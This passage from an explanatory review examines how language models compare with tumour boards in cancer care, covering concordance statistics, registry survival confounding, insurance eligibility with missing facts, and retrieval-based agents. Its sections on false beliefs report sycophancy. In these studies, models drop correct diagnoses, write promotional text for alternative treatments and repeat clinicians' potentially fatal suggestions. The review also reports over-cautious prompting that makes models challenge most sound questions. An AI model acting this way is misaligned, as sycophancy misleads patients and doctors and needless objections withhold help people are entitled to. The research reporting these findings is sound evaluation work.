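| 50 hepatocellular (Palzer and colleagues) | GPT-5.4 | 66% | 20% | 0.60 |
| | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 38% | 20% | 0.31 |

GPT-5.4's 66% agreement on hepatocellular carcinoma is more impressive than GPT-4o's 72.9%, because the Aachen board spread its decisions over nine options, and giving the same answer every time would have matched at most a fifth of them. Likewise, *Concordance between GPT-4 and a multidisciplinary tumor board in pancreatic cancer* reports 73.3% agreement, almost the same as GPT-4o's, but with a kappa of 0.64.

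Not every study corrects properly for chance agreement. Krollmann, Hunger and colleagues (2026), in *ChatGPT concordance with guidelines and tumour board treatment recommendations in gastrointestinal cancer*, give a kappa of 0.80 for a group in which 8 of 10 answers matched, which is just the percentage written as a decimal. They argue that chance agreement is close to zero when there are so many possible treatments. But chance agreement depends on how often doctors choose each treatment, and a few treatments usually account for most decisions.

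Agreement is also easier when the categories are broad. *Large Language Model Versus Multidisciplinary Team* reports 95.2% agreement on 125 patients with pancreatic cancer, and full agreement on the 22 with metastatic disease. Its researchers warn that, at this level of detail, the stage and whether the tumour can be removed largely determine the answer. The harder choices, such as which drugs to use, come afterwards.

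Even kappa can depend on luck, because models don't always give the same answer twice. When Jo and colleagues repeated each question, later answers differed from the first in 13% of cases for Gemini 3 Pro and 30% for GPT-4o. A doctor who asks once may therefore not get the model's most frequent answer. GPT-4o ranked first when the researchers counted only first answers. When they used each model's most frequent answer and left out ties, Gemini ranked first with 74.5%, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 rose from 48.6% to 66.3%.

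### Who was right when they disagreed?

Kappa measures agreement beyond chance, but it doesn't show who was right when the model and the board disagreed. The studies that looked more closely at these disagreements found some mistakes by models, some by boards, and many cases where it was hard to tell.

Some of the models' mistakes were factual errors. *When AI joins the table* (Dehdab, Afat and colleagues, 2026) tested GPT-4o on 138 patients with soft tissue sarcoma, a rare group of cancers. Two experts scored the answers against the board's decisions, and GPT-4o averaged 0.81 out of 1. It did best at considering each patient's history and worst at choosing chemotherapy, where 18 of 64 regimens were wrong.

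The experts also found four fabricated or unsupported statements:

- GPT-4o reported a rearranged chromosome, when the record described extra copies of a gene called MDM2.
- It assumed that a patient had already had surgery and recommended radiotherapy to follow it, although the plan was to treat the patient before surgery.
- It recommended a PET-CT scan that the guidelines didn't support.
- It misinterpreted tumour markers that doctors had ordered because of an earlier rectal cancer.

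Four errors in 138 cases is a low rate, but the false surgery changed the treatment plan, and an average score of 0.81 wouldn't reveal it. The test may have contributed to the errors, because the researchers entered all the patients in one continuous chat, and details from one patient could have affected the answer for another.

Other disagreements came from caution. In Palzer and colleagues' study, Claude Sonnet 4.6 disagreed with the board on 22 of the 50 bile duct and gallbladder cancers, and in 19 of these it recommended more tests. This lowered its score, but some of the recommendations may have been reasonable, because 19 of the 50 patients had no tissue sample confirming the diagnosis. Surgeons sometimes operate on a suspected bile duct cancer without one, so the board may have been right too. To find out, someone would have to check whether the result of each recommended test could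 have changed the treatment.

In four cases, the Aachen board recommended surgery for bile duct or gallbladder cancer and GPT-5.4 didn't. Surgeons removed the whole tumour in two of these patients, who had no major complications and were still alive at the last follow-up. In the other two, surgeons found after starting the operation that the cancer was inoperable. One had serious complications, and both have since died. Following GPT-5.4's advice might have denied the first two patients a chance of a cure and spared the other two an operation that couldn't help them. Four patients are far too few to show whose judgement was better overall.

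Boards and models may also deviate from guidelines for the same patients. Krollmann and colleagues gave GPT-5.4 the relevant guidelines and 30 real cases of pancreatic, stomach and bowel cancer after surgery. The model and the board each gave advice that fully matched the German guidelines in 21 cases, 17 of which were the same. Both deviated in five cases. We would expect about three shared deviations if they were unrelated, so the overlap is suggestive but could be chance.

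Many of the model's larger deviations concerned whether to give chemotherapy when the guideline leaves the choice open. Jo and colleagues found a similar pattern. All four of their models disagreed with the board in 17 cases, and this happened more often when the board had recorded low confidence, although it did so in only seven cases.

A disagreement with doctors can also be a model's most useful contribution. Buhr, Müller and colleagues (2026), in *Augmenting Head and Neck Multidisciplinary Tumor Board Recommendations*, ran two small models, gemma-3-12b and gpt-oss-20b, on an ordinary laptop during a German board's regular work. The board decided on each of 17 patients before looking at the models' advice. The ethics committee allowed the board to change its recommendation only if a model had raised something the board had overlooked or misjudged.

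In one case, gemma-3-12b flagged an unexpected finding on a CT scan that nobody had followed up, and the board added a follow-up examination. The same model ranked the board's preferred treatment first in only six of the 17 cases. A concordance score gives no credit for flagging the CT finding, and a model that always agreed with the board could not have prompted the extra examination.

The board members also reported potentially hazardous information in the models' advice, in 27% of their ratings of gemma-3-12b and 17% of their ratings of gpt-oss-20b. The rate of useful suggestions, one in 17 cases, is very uncertain, with a 95% confidence interval from about 0% to 29%. Both models are small, and larger ones may do better.

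A study in Hyderabad, India, also compared the quality of recommendations from a tumour board and ChatGPT, running GPT-4 or GPT-5. ESMO Daily Reporter's *Is artificial intelligence a reliable partner for multidisciplinary tumour boards?* reports that the two assessed 106 patients in parallel. They agreed fully on the main question in 54.7% of cases, partly in 33% and not at all in 12.3%. In the partly matching cases, reviewers preferred ChatGPT's recommendation 21 times and the board's 14 times. This difference could easily be chance, but the result shows why it's wrong to treat every departure from the board as the model's mistake.

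### Survival in the Korean liver cancer registry

Patients' survival might seem a better way to judge whether the model or the doctors were right. Yang, Lee and colleagues (2026) tried this in *Evaluating the clinical utility of large language models for hepatocellular carcinoma*, using a national Korean registry of 13,614 patients diagnosed with the disease between 2008 and 2020. Their study was much larger than any of the tumour board studies.

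In March 2025 the researchers gave GPT-4o, Gemini 2.0 and Claude 3.5 a spreadsheet of the patients, an explanation of its columns, and American and European guidelines. They asked each model to act as the treating doctor and fill in a new column with the single best treatment for each patient. Two liver specialists then checked whether each recommendation was the same broad type of treatment the patient had received. No patient was treated on the basis of a model's recommendation.

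The models matched the treatment given in only 27% to 33% of cases. The study's design may explain some of the mismatch. The models had no scans or details of the tumour's location in the liver, which a surgeon needs to decide whether to operate. The registry also recorded the treatment given, not what a tumour board had advised, and patients don't always get what the board recommends. In *Breast Cancer Multi‐Disciplinary Team Meetings in a Resource‐Constrained System*, a South African study, 88% of patients received the recommended treatment.

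A chatbot filling in a spreadsheet column may also write a simple rule and apply it to every row instead of assessing each patient individually. GPT-4o may have followed a rule close to "intermediate stage means TACE". TACE, in which doctors inject chemotherapy into the artery that feeds the tumour and then block it, is the standard guideline treatment for intermediate-stage disease. GPT-4o had 2,079 matches among patients at that stage, and exactly 2,079 of its matches in the whole study were for TACE.

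The researchers then used hazard ratios to compare the survival of patients whose treatment had matched a model's recommendation with that of the other patients. The hazard is the rate at which patients still alive at a given time die, and the hazard ratio is one group's hazard divided by the other's. A ratio of 0.74 means that patients in the matched group were dying at 74% of the rate of the others, not that they lived 26% longer. The table gives the ratios after adjustment for other differences between the patients.

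| Model | Matched the treatment given | Early stage | Intermediate stage | Advanced stage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 31.1% | 0.74 | 1.01 | 1.65 |
| Gemini 2.0 | 32.7% | 0.90 | 1.15 | 1.59 |
| Claude 3.5 | 26.8% | 0.85 | 1.06 | 1.48 |

In early disease, patients whose treatment matched a model's recommendation lived longer, but in advanced disease they died sooner. The study doesn't show that doctors should follow the models in early disease and ignore them in advanced disease.

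### Confounding by indication

Doctors choose treatments partly based on the severity of a patient's illness, which also affects how long the patient lives. This makes a treatment look better or worse than it is, a problem epidemiologists call confounding by indication.

Here is an invented example. A model recommends surgery for 100 patients with early liver cancer. Of these, 60 have good liver function and a 20% chance of dying within three years, and 40 have poor liver function and a 50% chance. Suppose that surgery and TACE work equally well, so the choice between them has no effect on survival. The doctors prefer to operate on patients with good livers:

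| Treatment | Good liver function | Poor liver function | Expected deaths within three years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Surgery (matches the model) | 50 | 10 | 15 of 60 (25%) |
| TACE (does not match) | 10 | 30 | 17 of 40 (43%) |

The patients whose treatment matched the model's advice do much better, even though the advice made no difference. They were healthier to begin with.

Yang and colleagues' patients differed in this way. The researchers fitted decision trees to the doctors' decisions and to each model's recommendations to see which factors drove them. Cancer stage mattered most to both the doctors' and the models' choices. After that, the doctors' choices depended more on signs of liver function, such as platelet count and how quickly the blood clots, while the models' choices depended more on the tumour, including its size and whether it had grown into the portal vein.

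GPT-4o recommended surgery for 843 patients with early-stage disease whose doctors used TACE instead. Overall, the early-stage patients who didn't get the treatment GPT-4o recommended were about three years older than those who did, and had worse liver function. The doctors had probably judged that surgery would be unsafe for many of them.

The bias was reversed in advanced disease. GPT-4o mostly recommended drugs such as sorafenib, or care aimed only at comfort, while doctors often chose TACE or another local treatment for patients whose livers still worked well and whose cancer hadn't spread far. As a result, the cancer had spread beyond the liver in 62% of the patients whose treatment matched GPT-4o's recommendation, but in only 24% of the others. If a model correctly recommended comfort care for a dying patient and doctors gave that care, the patient's death would count in the matched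 group.

The researchers tried to correct for these differences. One method gave some patients more weight than others so that the two groups looked alike on everything the registry recorded. They also repeated the analysis using only patients who had survived at least a year. The pattern remained, which is reasonable evidence that the recorded differences don't fully explain it.

But the adjustments weakened the pattern. For GPT-4o, the hazard ratio in early disease was 0.63 before adjustment and between 0.74 and 0.85 afterwards, depending on the method. In advanced disease it fell from 2.27 to between 1.51 and 1.65. Confounding therefore explains part of the original difference, and factors that the registry didn't record could explain some or all of the rest. These include the tumour's exact position, some of the patient's other illnesses and what the patient wanted.

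The researchers found similar evidence when they compared patients who received the same type of treatment. Those whose treatment matched a model's recommendation didn't consistently live longer than the others. If the models had been good at identifying who would benefit from each treatment, we might expect a clearer advantage.

None of this proves that the doctors were right. Some of the 843 patients who had TACE might have lived longer if surgeons had operated, as GPT-4o recommended. GPT-4o also recommended sorafenib for 670 patients with advanced disease who received only supportive care. Some of them may have missed a useful drug, while others were probably too ill to take it. Nobody can tell from the registry which patients would have done better on the other treatment, because it only records how they fared on the one they received.

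Yang and colleagues acknowledge that their results are associations and can't show whether the models' advice would work. They still conclude that the models lack enough awareness of context for complex decisions. They may well be right about these three models, which companies have since replaced, but the evidence is the models' neglect of liver function, not the survival figures.

### Boards also disagree with each other

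If survival can't easily show who was right, the doctors' decision needs to be as good a reference as possible, and a single doctor's opinion is a weak one. In *Evaluating Treatment Plan Modifications from Surgeons’ Initial Recommendations to Multidisciplinary Tumor Board*, a board reviewed surgeons' proposed plans for 216 patients. It replaced 25% of the plans entirely and added to another 38%. The surgeons and the board nearly always agreed on whether to aim for a cure (kappa 0.89), so most of the changes concerned how to treat the patient.

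Boards also differ from one another. Jo and colleagues cite earlier research in which several boards reviewed the same pancreatic cancers and disagreed on whether surgeons could remove the tumour and on how to treat it. This limits what a concordance score can show. If two good boards would agree on only 75% of a set of cases, a model that agrees with one of them 75% of the time is doing as well as another board would, and 95% agreement may only mean that the model has learned one hospital's habits.

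Few studies measure this limit. The BEACON study in Paris will do so by giving each invented case to two separate boards. Konzmann and colleagues also describe a sarcoma study involving 21 specialist centres, in which Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1 often failed to match the experts' consensus. This is more worrying than a failure to match one board, because the consensus is less likely to reflect local habits.

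A better reference would also allow for more than one right answer. Several boards could independently sort each patient's possible treatments into preferred, acceptable and unsafe. For Helen, FOLFOX and FOLFIRI with cetuximab would both be acceptable, and a model would lose no points for choosing the one she didn't receive. If her tumour had a RAS mutation, cetuximab would be unsafe, and recommending it would be scored separately from a harmless difference in preference. Where the boards couldn't agree, the fair test would be whether the model flagged the decision as difficult.

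The reviewers should also judge the model's and the boards' recommendations without knowing which is which, using the same scans and records that the boards had. This would take much more work than looking up old decisions, since specialists would have to assess every case again. But a few hundred cases assessed this way would be more informative than thousands of comparisons with the treatments patients happened to receive.

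Even then, the result would measure only the quality of the model's advice on its own. Konzmann and colleagues call for trials that test whether a model improves doctors' decisions. Buhr and colleagues made a small start by using whether the board changed its mind as their main outcome. A larger trial could randomly assign cases to a board with or without the model's advice, then compare mistakes, complications and survival. Random assignment would make the two groups of patients similar at the start, including in ways that no registry records.

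## What happens when information is missing or the question contains a false belief?

Exam questions supply the relevant facts in neutral language, but real questions often don't. A busy doctor may leave out a biomarker, and a patient may ask about a useless treatment as though it worked. A safe model would notice the missing fact and correct the mistaken belief.

### Missing information

The most direct test of missing information in cancer care concerns health insurance coverage. South Korea's national insurer pays for a cancer drug only if the patient meets certain conditions. Seo, Kim and Kim (2026) tested whether six models could apply the rules for cervical, uterine and ovarian cancer in *Assessing Eligibility for Anticancer Drug Health Insurance Reimbursement Using Large Language Models*. They wrote 222 cases, three for each of 74 regimens.

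One set of three cases concerns topotecan for recurrent cervical cancer. A patient is eligible for it as second-line treatment but not as first-line treatment. If the case doesn't give the line of therapy, the right answer is "undeterminable". The researchers gave each model the insurer's official rules and defined all three answers in the prompt.

Overall accuracy ranged from 77.9% for GPT-5.4 to 88.7% for Gemini 3.1 Pro. The models recognised 93.2% to 98.6% of the eligible cases and 86.5% to 97.3% of the ineligible ones, but only 44.6% to 70.3% of those that lacked a necessary fact. The table shows how they answered these 74 cases.

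| Model | "Undeterminable" (correct) | "Eligible" | "Ineligible" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 52 (70.3%) | 21 | 1 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 42 (56.8%) | 31 | 1 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 41 (55.4%) | 33 | 0 |
| GPT-5 Mini | 41 (55.4%) | 31 | 2 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 39 (52.7%) | 35 | 0 |
| GPT-5.4 | 33 (44.6%) | 37 | 4 |

Of the 196 wrong answers in the table, 188 were "eligible", which treated the missing fact as if it met the condition. These answers made up 83% of all the errors in the study. In a clinic, a model that made the same error might recommend cetuximab for Helen before anyone knew her RAS status. Only 19 of the models' 267 "undeterminable" answers were wrong, so needless caution was rare.

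The models probably filled in some missing information because they had misread the conditions for a regimen. They often overlooked subheadings that limited a regimen to one purpose, such as maintenance treatment, and most missed a footnote restricting some immunotherapy drugs to designated hospitals. If a model overlooks a condition, it can't flag that the information needed to check it is missing. For uterine cancer, where a regimen could have up to 11 conditions, the models identified only 16.7% of the undeterminable cases. Telling them to check every condition step by step made no significant difference.

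Insurance rules are also stricter than medical judgement. If a record mentions no earlier treatment, a doctor may reasonably infer that there was none, while an insurer's reviewer treats the evidence as missing. Some of the models' assumptions might therefore be sensible in a clinic. But the cases were tidy lists of invented facts, and gaps are probably harder to spot in a real record. No experts answered the same questions for comparison.

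Gemini 3.1 Pro was the best of the six models at withholding judgement, but it was one of the two that most often committed to an answer too early on the NCCN guideline items. The prompt listed "undeterminable" as a permitted answer, which may explain part of the difference. Seo and colleagues cite earlier research in which models abstained more safely when given an explicit option to abstain.

Doctors also lack information early in an illness, before test results arrive. Rao and colleagues tested 21 models with partial and full information, in a study that was not about cancer. According to a press release from Mass General Brigham, the models nearly always found the final diagnosis once they had all the facts, but every model failed more than 80% of the time when it had to list the possible diagnoses earlier on.

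Missing information may not explain the whole gap, since a list of possible diagnoses can be wrong in more ways than a single diagnosis can. In the study, each model received the next set of facts even if its list was poor. A doctor who relied on a poor list might never order the test that reveals the diagnosis.

### False beliefs in patients' questions

The older models that Hager and colleagues tested changed their diagnoses when the same facts came in a different order. Wording can also change an answer, especially if it shows what the user believes. Sycophancy is a model's tendency to agree with the user at the expense of accuracy. In one example from *The Patient Is Always Right?* (2026), a model dropped its correct diagnosis within one turn because the patient believed in an invented illness, "Vorliera syndrome".

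*When helpfulness backfires*, a 2025 study, found that models produced false medical information in response to illogical requests, even when they had the knowledge to recognise the error. A likely cause of this sycophancy is that developers train models to be helpful and agreeable, which can conflict with telling people they are wrong.

Kouzy, Vinjamuri and colleagues (2026) ran the largest experiment on this in cancer care, reported in *Validation Bias in Large Language Model Responses to Cancer Treatment Queries*. They tested 14 models on 15 standard treatments, such as mastectomy, and 15 alternative ones, such as ivermectin. Each conversation followed a five-message script. In the positive version, the user asks about the treatment's effectiveness, mentions a friend who improved, asks for confirmation that it is safe, thanks the model for recommending it, and requests promotional text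 for a blog. The negative version swaps words such as "effective" and "improved" for their opposites.

The researchers called a user's wording "evidence-misaligned" if it promoted an alternative treatment or cast doubt on a standard one. Across 1,272 conversations, unsafe responses appeared in 14.4% of those with misaligned wording and 5.1% of the others. The effect was clearest for alternative treatments, where the rate was 15.4% when users promoted the treatment and 1.6% when they doubted it. For standard treatments, the rate was 13.4% when users doubted the treatment and 8.7% when they supported it, a difference that could be due to chance.

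These figures don't show how often a worried patient would get dangerous advice. Of the 125 unsafe conversations, 111 contained what the researchers called a critical failure, and in 105 of these the model had written promotional text, which few patients ask for. At least 19 of the critical failures came from conversations that supported standard treatments, where promotional text would do little harm. More worryingly, models actively endorsed something harmful in 43 conversations, or 3.4% of all conversations.

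The unsafe rate ranged from 0.8% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, o3-mini and Gemini 1.5 Flash to 36.8% for a version of DeepSeek R1, although that figure comes from only 38 conversations. Two very small models, Gemma 3 4B and Llama 3.2 3B, produced about half of the unsafe conversations. A hospital's choice of model could therefore matter more than how its patients word their questions. The researchers ran the tests between March and September 2025, and companies have since replaced many of these models.

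Another model, GPT-5-mini, scored the conversations. On 88 that people also scored, its overall rating matched theirs 73% of the time, and its agreement beyond chance on individual criteria was weak to moderate (kappa 0.25 to 0.56). It was more lenient than the people, so the true unsafe rates may be higher. But the people rated only two of the 88 conversations unsafe, which is too few to show how well GPT-5-mini recognises unsafe conversations.

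### Questions built on a myth

Many false beliefs are less obvious than a claim that ivermectin cures cancer. *Cancer-Myth* (Zhu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of someone who asks how an uncle with colorectal cancer can manage his social life with a permanent colostomy bag. A model could give kind and accurate advice about living with a bag but fail to mention that surgeons can often reconnect the bowel, so he may not need the bag permanently.

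The researchers collected 994 myths about cancer treatment and had language models turn them into patients' questions. They kept questions in which GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Pro or Claude 3.5 Sonnet had failed to correct the false belief. Cancer doctors then checked a selection of these, which left 585. GPT-5 fully corrected the false belief in 42.1% of the remaining questions, Gemini 2.5 Pro in 41.4%, Claude 4 Sonnet in 40.0% and GPT-4o in 5.8%.

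GPT-5 would probably correct a larger share of patients' ordinary misconceptions, because the questions are ones that earlier models had got wrong. In the same paper, three cancer doctors rated answers to 25 questions from a cancer charity's website without knowing who had written the answers. GPT-4 Turbo averaged 4.13 out of 5, compared with 3.20 for the charity's social workers. However, the doctors noticed that the models often did not correct patients' misunderstandings.

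Gemini 3 Flash, a newer model, has not clearly done better. Wang, Shwartz and Gonen (2026), in *Don't 'Well, Actually' Me Unless You Know What You're Talking About*, found that it fully corrected the false belief in 29% of a sample of Cancer-Myth questions. They used a different marking scale and a different model as judge, so we can't conclude from the 29% that Gemini 3 Flash is worse than GPT-5.

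Reasoning before answering helps models a little. Sathyanathan, Vasisht and Pruthi (2026), in *Evaluating Reasoning Models for Queries with Presuppositions*, tested models on about 13,000 claims, including about 1,900 about health. Reasoning raised overall accuracy by 2 to 11 percentage points, but the models still left 26% to 42% of the false claims unchallenged. They did worst when the user demanded an article with evidence for the claim. Reasoning also made them less likely to give a neutral answer, so they sounded more confident when they were wrong.

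### Assumptions in a clinician's question

Suppose a doctor covering for Helen's oncologist asks a model what dose of cetuximab to add to her FOLFIRI. The doctor states nothing false but assumes that someone has checked her tumour for a RAS mutation. If the laboratory hasn't reported yet, the model could calculate the dose correctly and still give bad advice. A safer answer would start with a request for the RAS result. If the doctor wrote that her tumour was RAS wild-type but the report showed a mutation, the model would have to contradict the doctor.

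*Clinician input steers AI toward accurate and harmful recommendations* (Lopez, Everett and colleagues, 2026) measured how a clinician's opinion affects a model's diagnosis, using 61 published hospital cases and 21 versions of eight models. Each model first listed possible diagnoses by itself. It then received the case again with a clinician's list, the clinician's proposed next steps, and an instruction to do its own analysis.

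When the clinician's list included the correct diagnosis, the models included it 20.4 percentage points more often than they did without the list, though some of this gain was copying. When the list omitted the correct diagnosis, the models included it 5.4 points less often on average. GPT-4o's rate fell by 29.8 points, while Gemini 3 Pro's hardly fell. Clinicians rated some of the misguided next steps as potentially fatal. GPT-4o repeated 78% of these at least once in 20 attempts, and Gemini 3 Pro, at its high reasoning setting, repeated 11%.

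Because doctors are often right, a model that rarely changes its answer when they disagree can miss valid corrections. GPT-5 with reasoning abandoned a correct diagnosis only 6% to 7% of the time when given a plausible argument for a wrong one. But when its diagnosis was wrong and the clinician argued for the right one, it changed its diagnosis only 26% to 28% of the time. GPT-4o changed its diagnosis almost every time in both situations.

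A convincing argument can also lead newer models to abandon correct answers. Zhu, Pan and colleagues (2026) tested GPT-4o, Qwen3.7-plus and Claude Sonnet 5 on 308 exam-style questions in *AI Can Be Easily Persuaded in Clinical Decision Making*. A clinician's made-up argument for a wrong option led the models to change about 30% of their correct answers. The clinician's rank had a smaller effect. When an answer came without an argument, the models switched to it 2% to 4% of the time if it came from a medical student and 6% to 14% of the time if it came from a specialist.

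Neither experiment focused on oncology, but a doctor could easily adopt one of Lopez and colleagues' remedies. Adding a sentence such as "I am not confident in my reasoning" restored the accuracy that GPT-5 had lost because of the clinician's mistakes, without reducing the benefit of good advice. The added sentence didn't reliably stop GPT-5 from repeating the most dangerous suggestions. The researchers also recommend asking an easily swayed model for its opinion before giving one's own.

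### The cost of caution

A model abstains when it declines to make a recommendation and instead asks for more information or passes the case to a clinician. Chatbots seldom do this without prompting. In BMJ (2026), chatbots refused to answer only 2 of 250 health questions. In *Knowing When to Abstain* (2026), researchers removed important facts from medical questions. A model abstained in only 13% of the cases where human reviewers thought it should, although 71% of its abstentions were appropriate. The sample may have been small, because as few as 49 questions could produce these percentages.

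Abstaining whenever information is missing would also be a poor policy. *ClinDet-Bench* (2026) points out that most tests of abstention don't check whether a model recognises when a decision is still possible. If Helen's tumour had a RAS mutation, her oncologist could rule out cetuximab without waiting for the DPYD result. A model that abstained until every result arrived would delay her treatment unnecessarily.

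Prompts that encourage caution have a similar drawback. Zhu, Chen and colleagues used software to find a prompt that warned models about false beliefs. The prompt raised Gemini 2.5 Pro's score on the Cancer-Myth questions from 41% to 88%. But the model also wrongly reported false beliefs in 32% of a separate set of sound questions, up from 4%, and its MedQA score fell from 92% to 85%.

Wang and colleagues tried two such prompts with Gemini 3 Flash, one adjusted using only questions with false beliefs and the other using sound questions as well. From 100 ordinary chatbot questions, they estimated that about 13% contain a false belief. The table applies their results to 1,000 questions, of which 130 would contain a false belief and 870 would be sound.

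| Prompt | False beliefs fully corrected | Sound questions needlessly challenged |
|---|---|---|
| No special prompt | 38 of 130 | 0 of 870 |
| Adjusted on false beliefs only | 126 of 130 | about 650 of 870 |
| Adjusted on both kinds | 65 of 130 | 26 of 870 |

The first prompt would be unusable, because patients and doctors would soon learn to ignore the objections it produced. The second seems a reasonable trade-off, although it still leaves half of the false beliefs at least partly uncorrected. Both may raise fewer false alarms in practice, because the sound questions in the test were unusually tricky. Language models had flagged every one of them as containing a false belief before doctors decided that it didn't. Patients with cancer may also hold false beliefs more often than 13% of the time, which would make caution more worthwhile.

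The cautious prompts seem to make models reject more assumptions without making them much better at telling true ones from false ones. When Wang and colleagues asked Gemini 3 Flash to check the assumptions one at a time, it rejected 93% of the false ones but also 67% of the true ones.

Wang and colleagues got an even more extreme result by further training a small model, Qwen2.5-7B, to correct false beliefs. The share of Cancer-Myth questions that it fully corrected rose from 1% to 62%, but it then objected to every sound question about cancer. All the cancer questions in its training had contained a false belief, and the sound questions had come from a general science set, so it may have learned to object to any mention of cancer. Training on both sound and flawed cancer questions might work much better, but this experiment didn't test that.

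Ordinary software can handle some of the predictable cases. A program could check for a RAS result whenever a doctor asks about cetuximab, and prompt the doctor for one if it's missing. This would catch the covering doctor's assumption without making the model challenge other questions more often. It wouldn't help the man who wrongly expects to need a colostomy bag for life, because nobody can write a rule for every false belief.

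## Do retrieval, web search and agents close the gap?

A model used alone can miss recent guideline changes, and it can't look up a RAS result that nobody typed in. Developers use retrieval and web search to fix the first problem, and agents to fix both. The model still has to apply the text it finds to the patient, and models used alone often failed at this when a patient had to change pathways.

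### From a question to a cited answer

Suppose Helen's FOLFIRI and cetuximab have stopped working and her oncologist asks a retrieval system what to give next. *Development and validation of an autonomous artificial intelligence agent for clinical decision-making* (Ferber, El Nahhas and colleagues, 2025) describes a system built on GPT-4 that would handle the question in five steps: index, search, select, answer and cite.

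The developers build the index before anyone asks a question. Ferber and colleagues collected about 6,800 documents, including guidelines from ASCO and ESMO, and cut the text into passages of 128, 256 or 512 tokens (words or parts of words). Another model then turned each passage into an embedding, a list of 3,072 numbers that represents its meaning. An index can easily go out of date. If nobody has replaced a guideline from April 2025, the system will present its old rule on encorafenib as current. The index can also miss parts of a guideline. Ferber's team removed graphics and any tables that their conversion software had corrupted, which would be a serious loss for a guideline drawn as flowcharts, like NCCN's.

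To search the index, the system turns the question into an embedding too and compares it with every passage. The usual measure is cosine similarity:

similarity = (q · p) / (|q| × |p|)

Here q is the question's list of numbers and p is the passage's. The top line is the sum of the products of numbers in the same position, and the bottom line corrects for the size of the numbers. Passages with a similarity near 1 are the closest in meaning. A long question about a patient covers several topics, so GPT-4 first splits it into up to 12 narrower questions, and the system finds the 40 closest passages for each. If none of the narrower questions mentions that Helen has already had irinotecan, the search may miss the passage on what to give afterwards.

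The closest passages aren't always relevant. A question about which drug is approved for lung cancer closely resembles a sentence stating that a certain drug is not approved for it. A separate model therefore reorders the 40 passages for each question by relevance and keeps the best ten, though it can discard the only useful one. For 12 questions, this leaves up to 120 passages, and the system removes duplicates before passing them to GPT-4.

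GPT-4 then writes the answer from the passages and the patient's details, and it may apply sound advice to a patient it doesn't suit. ESMO's advice to follow an irinotecan-based regimen with an oxaliplatin-based one fits Helen, but it would be poor advice for someone whose hands oxaliplatin had already damaged. Developers also have to decide what the model does when the search finds nothing useful. A model limited to the passages will refuse some questions it could have answered, while one allowed to use its own knowledge can make something up. Better searching reduces both problems. Zhang (2026), who introduced MSIC-Bench, a benchmark on cancers with microsatellite instability, concludes that developers should now focus on the retrieval component and on curating good, complete sources.

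The system also attaches a source to each statement. Four clinicians checked 257 of these citations and found that 194 (75.5%) supported the statement, 59 were irrelevant and four contradicted it. About a quarter of the citations were no help in checking the answer, though they might still affect how much a doctor trusts it.

### What an agent adds

In Ferber and colleagues' system, retrieval comes only after GPT-4 has worked as an agent, passing the result of one tool to the next where necessary. The tools include:

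- MedSAM, a program that outlines tumours on scans
- a version of GPT-4 that writes reports on scans
- image models that predict microsatellite instability and KRAS or BRAF mutations from tissue slides
- OncoKB, a database of cancer mutations and the drugs that target them
- Google, PubMed and a calculator

For one invented patient, GPT-4 used MedSAM to outline the tumour on two scans from different dates, then used the calculator to find that the tumour had grown by a factor of 2.14. For another, it used an image model to confirm a suspected BRAF mutation, then looked up the treatment in OncoKB.

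An agent can fail by not using a tool or by giving it the wrong input. The 20 test cases required 64 tool uses, of which GPT-4 made 56 successfully and skipped the other eight. Llama-3 70B, an older open model, made only 39.1% of the required uses successfully and sometimes gave MedSAM invented tumour locations to outline.

A tool's output can also be wrong or misleading, which is harder to notice because the agent builds on it. For example, MedSAM measures a tumour's area, but RECIST, the usual standard for judging growth on scans, requires a rise of at least 20% in diameter. A tumour whose area has grown by 30% is only about 14% wider (√1.3 ≈ 1.14), so an agent that applied the 20% threshold to areas would declare the treatment a failure too early. Ferber and colleagues had no expert outlines to check MedSAM's against. In two cases, however, the agent pointed out that a mutation in the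 record disagreed with the image model's prediction, and it recommended a genetic test.

Tools help most clearly with arithmetic. The review *Are artificial intelligence (AI) agents ready for medicine and biomedical research?* cites an experiment in which giving GPT-based agents purpose-built calculators cut their rate of wrong answers on clinical calculations from 64% to 4.8%.

### How good was the oncology agent?

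Ferber and colleagues tested their agent on 20 fictional patients, most of whom had cancers of the digestive system. They listed 109 treatments, tests and other points that good answers should contain. The agent included 95 of them (87.2%), while GPT-4 alone included 30.3%. GPT-4 alone had no way to measure the scans or analyse the tissue slides, so it lacked facts that many of the answers depended on. The difference in scores therefore doesn't reflect reasoning alone, and the comparison can't separate the effect of the tools from the effect of retrieval.

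The paper's abstract reports correct conclusions in 91.0% of cases, but this figure is the share of statements, rather than patients, that clinicians judged correct (223 of 245). They judged 16 statements wrong and six potentially harmful. If each potentially harmful statement concerned a different patient, nearly a third of the patients would have had one.

The test was also easier than clinical work. A radiologist had picked one or two images from each patient's scans, and the tissue slides came from the same public collection the researchers had used to train the image models. *Agentic systems in computational pathology*, a later review, describes the results as evidence of technical feasibility, not clinical effectiveness.

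A newer agent from the same group, MIRA, had to collect much more of the information itself. *Towards autonomous medical artificial intelligence agents* (Ferber, Hilgers and colleagues, 2026) tested it on real emergency cases in a simulated health record. MIRA questioned a patient played by another model, ordered tests and made a diagnosis. It was right in 87.8% of 311 cases, compared with 78.1% for four board-certified physicians working under the same conditions. On pancreatic cancer, the only cancer among the eight diagnoses, it did about as well as the physicians, though there were only 21 cases. This is good evidence that agents can now gather missing facts, at least when the record contains them. However, diagnosing appendicitis is very different from choosing a second-line cancer treatment.

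### Where the right text helps

Retrieval helps most when the answer is an entry in a database. In *A context-augmented large language model for accurate precision oncology medicine recommendations*, Jun, Tanaka and colleagues (2026) connected a model to the Molecular Oncology Almanac, which links tumour features to drugs. The system answered up to 95% of synthetic questions correctly. Their preprint, *Implementing a context-augmented large language model to guide precision cancer medicine*, reports that the model alone scored 54% to 69% on 234 drug-biomarker pairs.

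The system also correctly answered 93% of real questions from oncologists. Dana-Farber, the Boston cancer centre where the tool was developed, puts the number of questions at about 100, so the true rate could plausibly be between 86% and 97%. Dana-Farber restricts the tool to research. These results show that retrieval can fix gaps in a model's knowledge of drugs and biomarkers, but not whether the model can identify patients who are too frail for the drug it has found.

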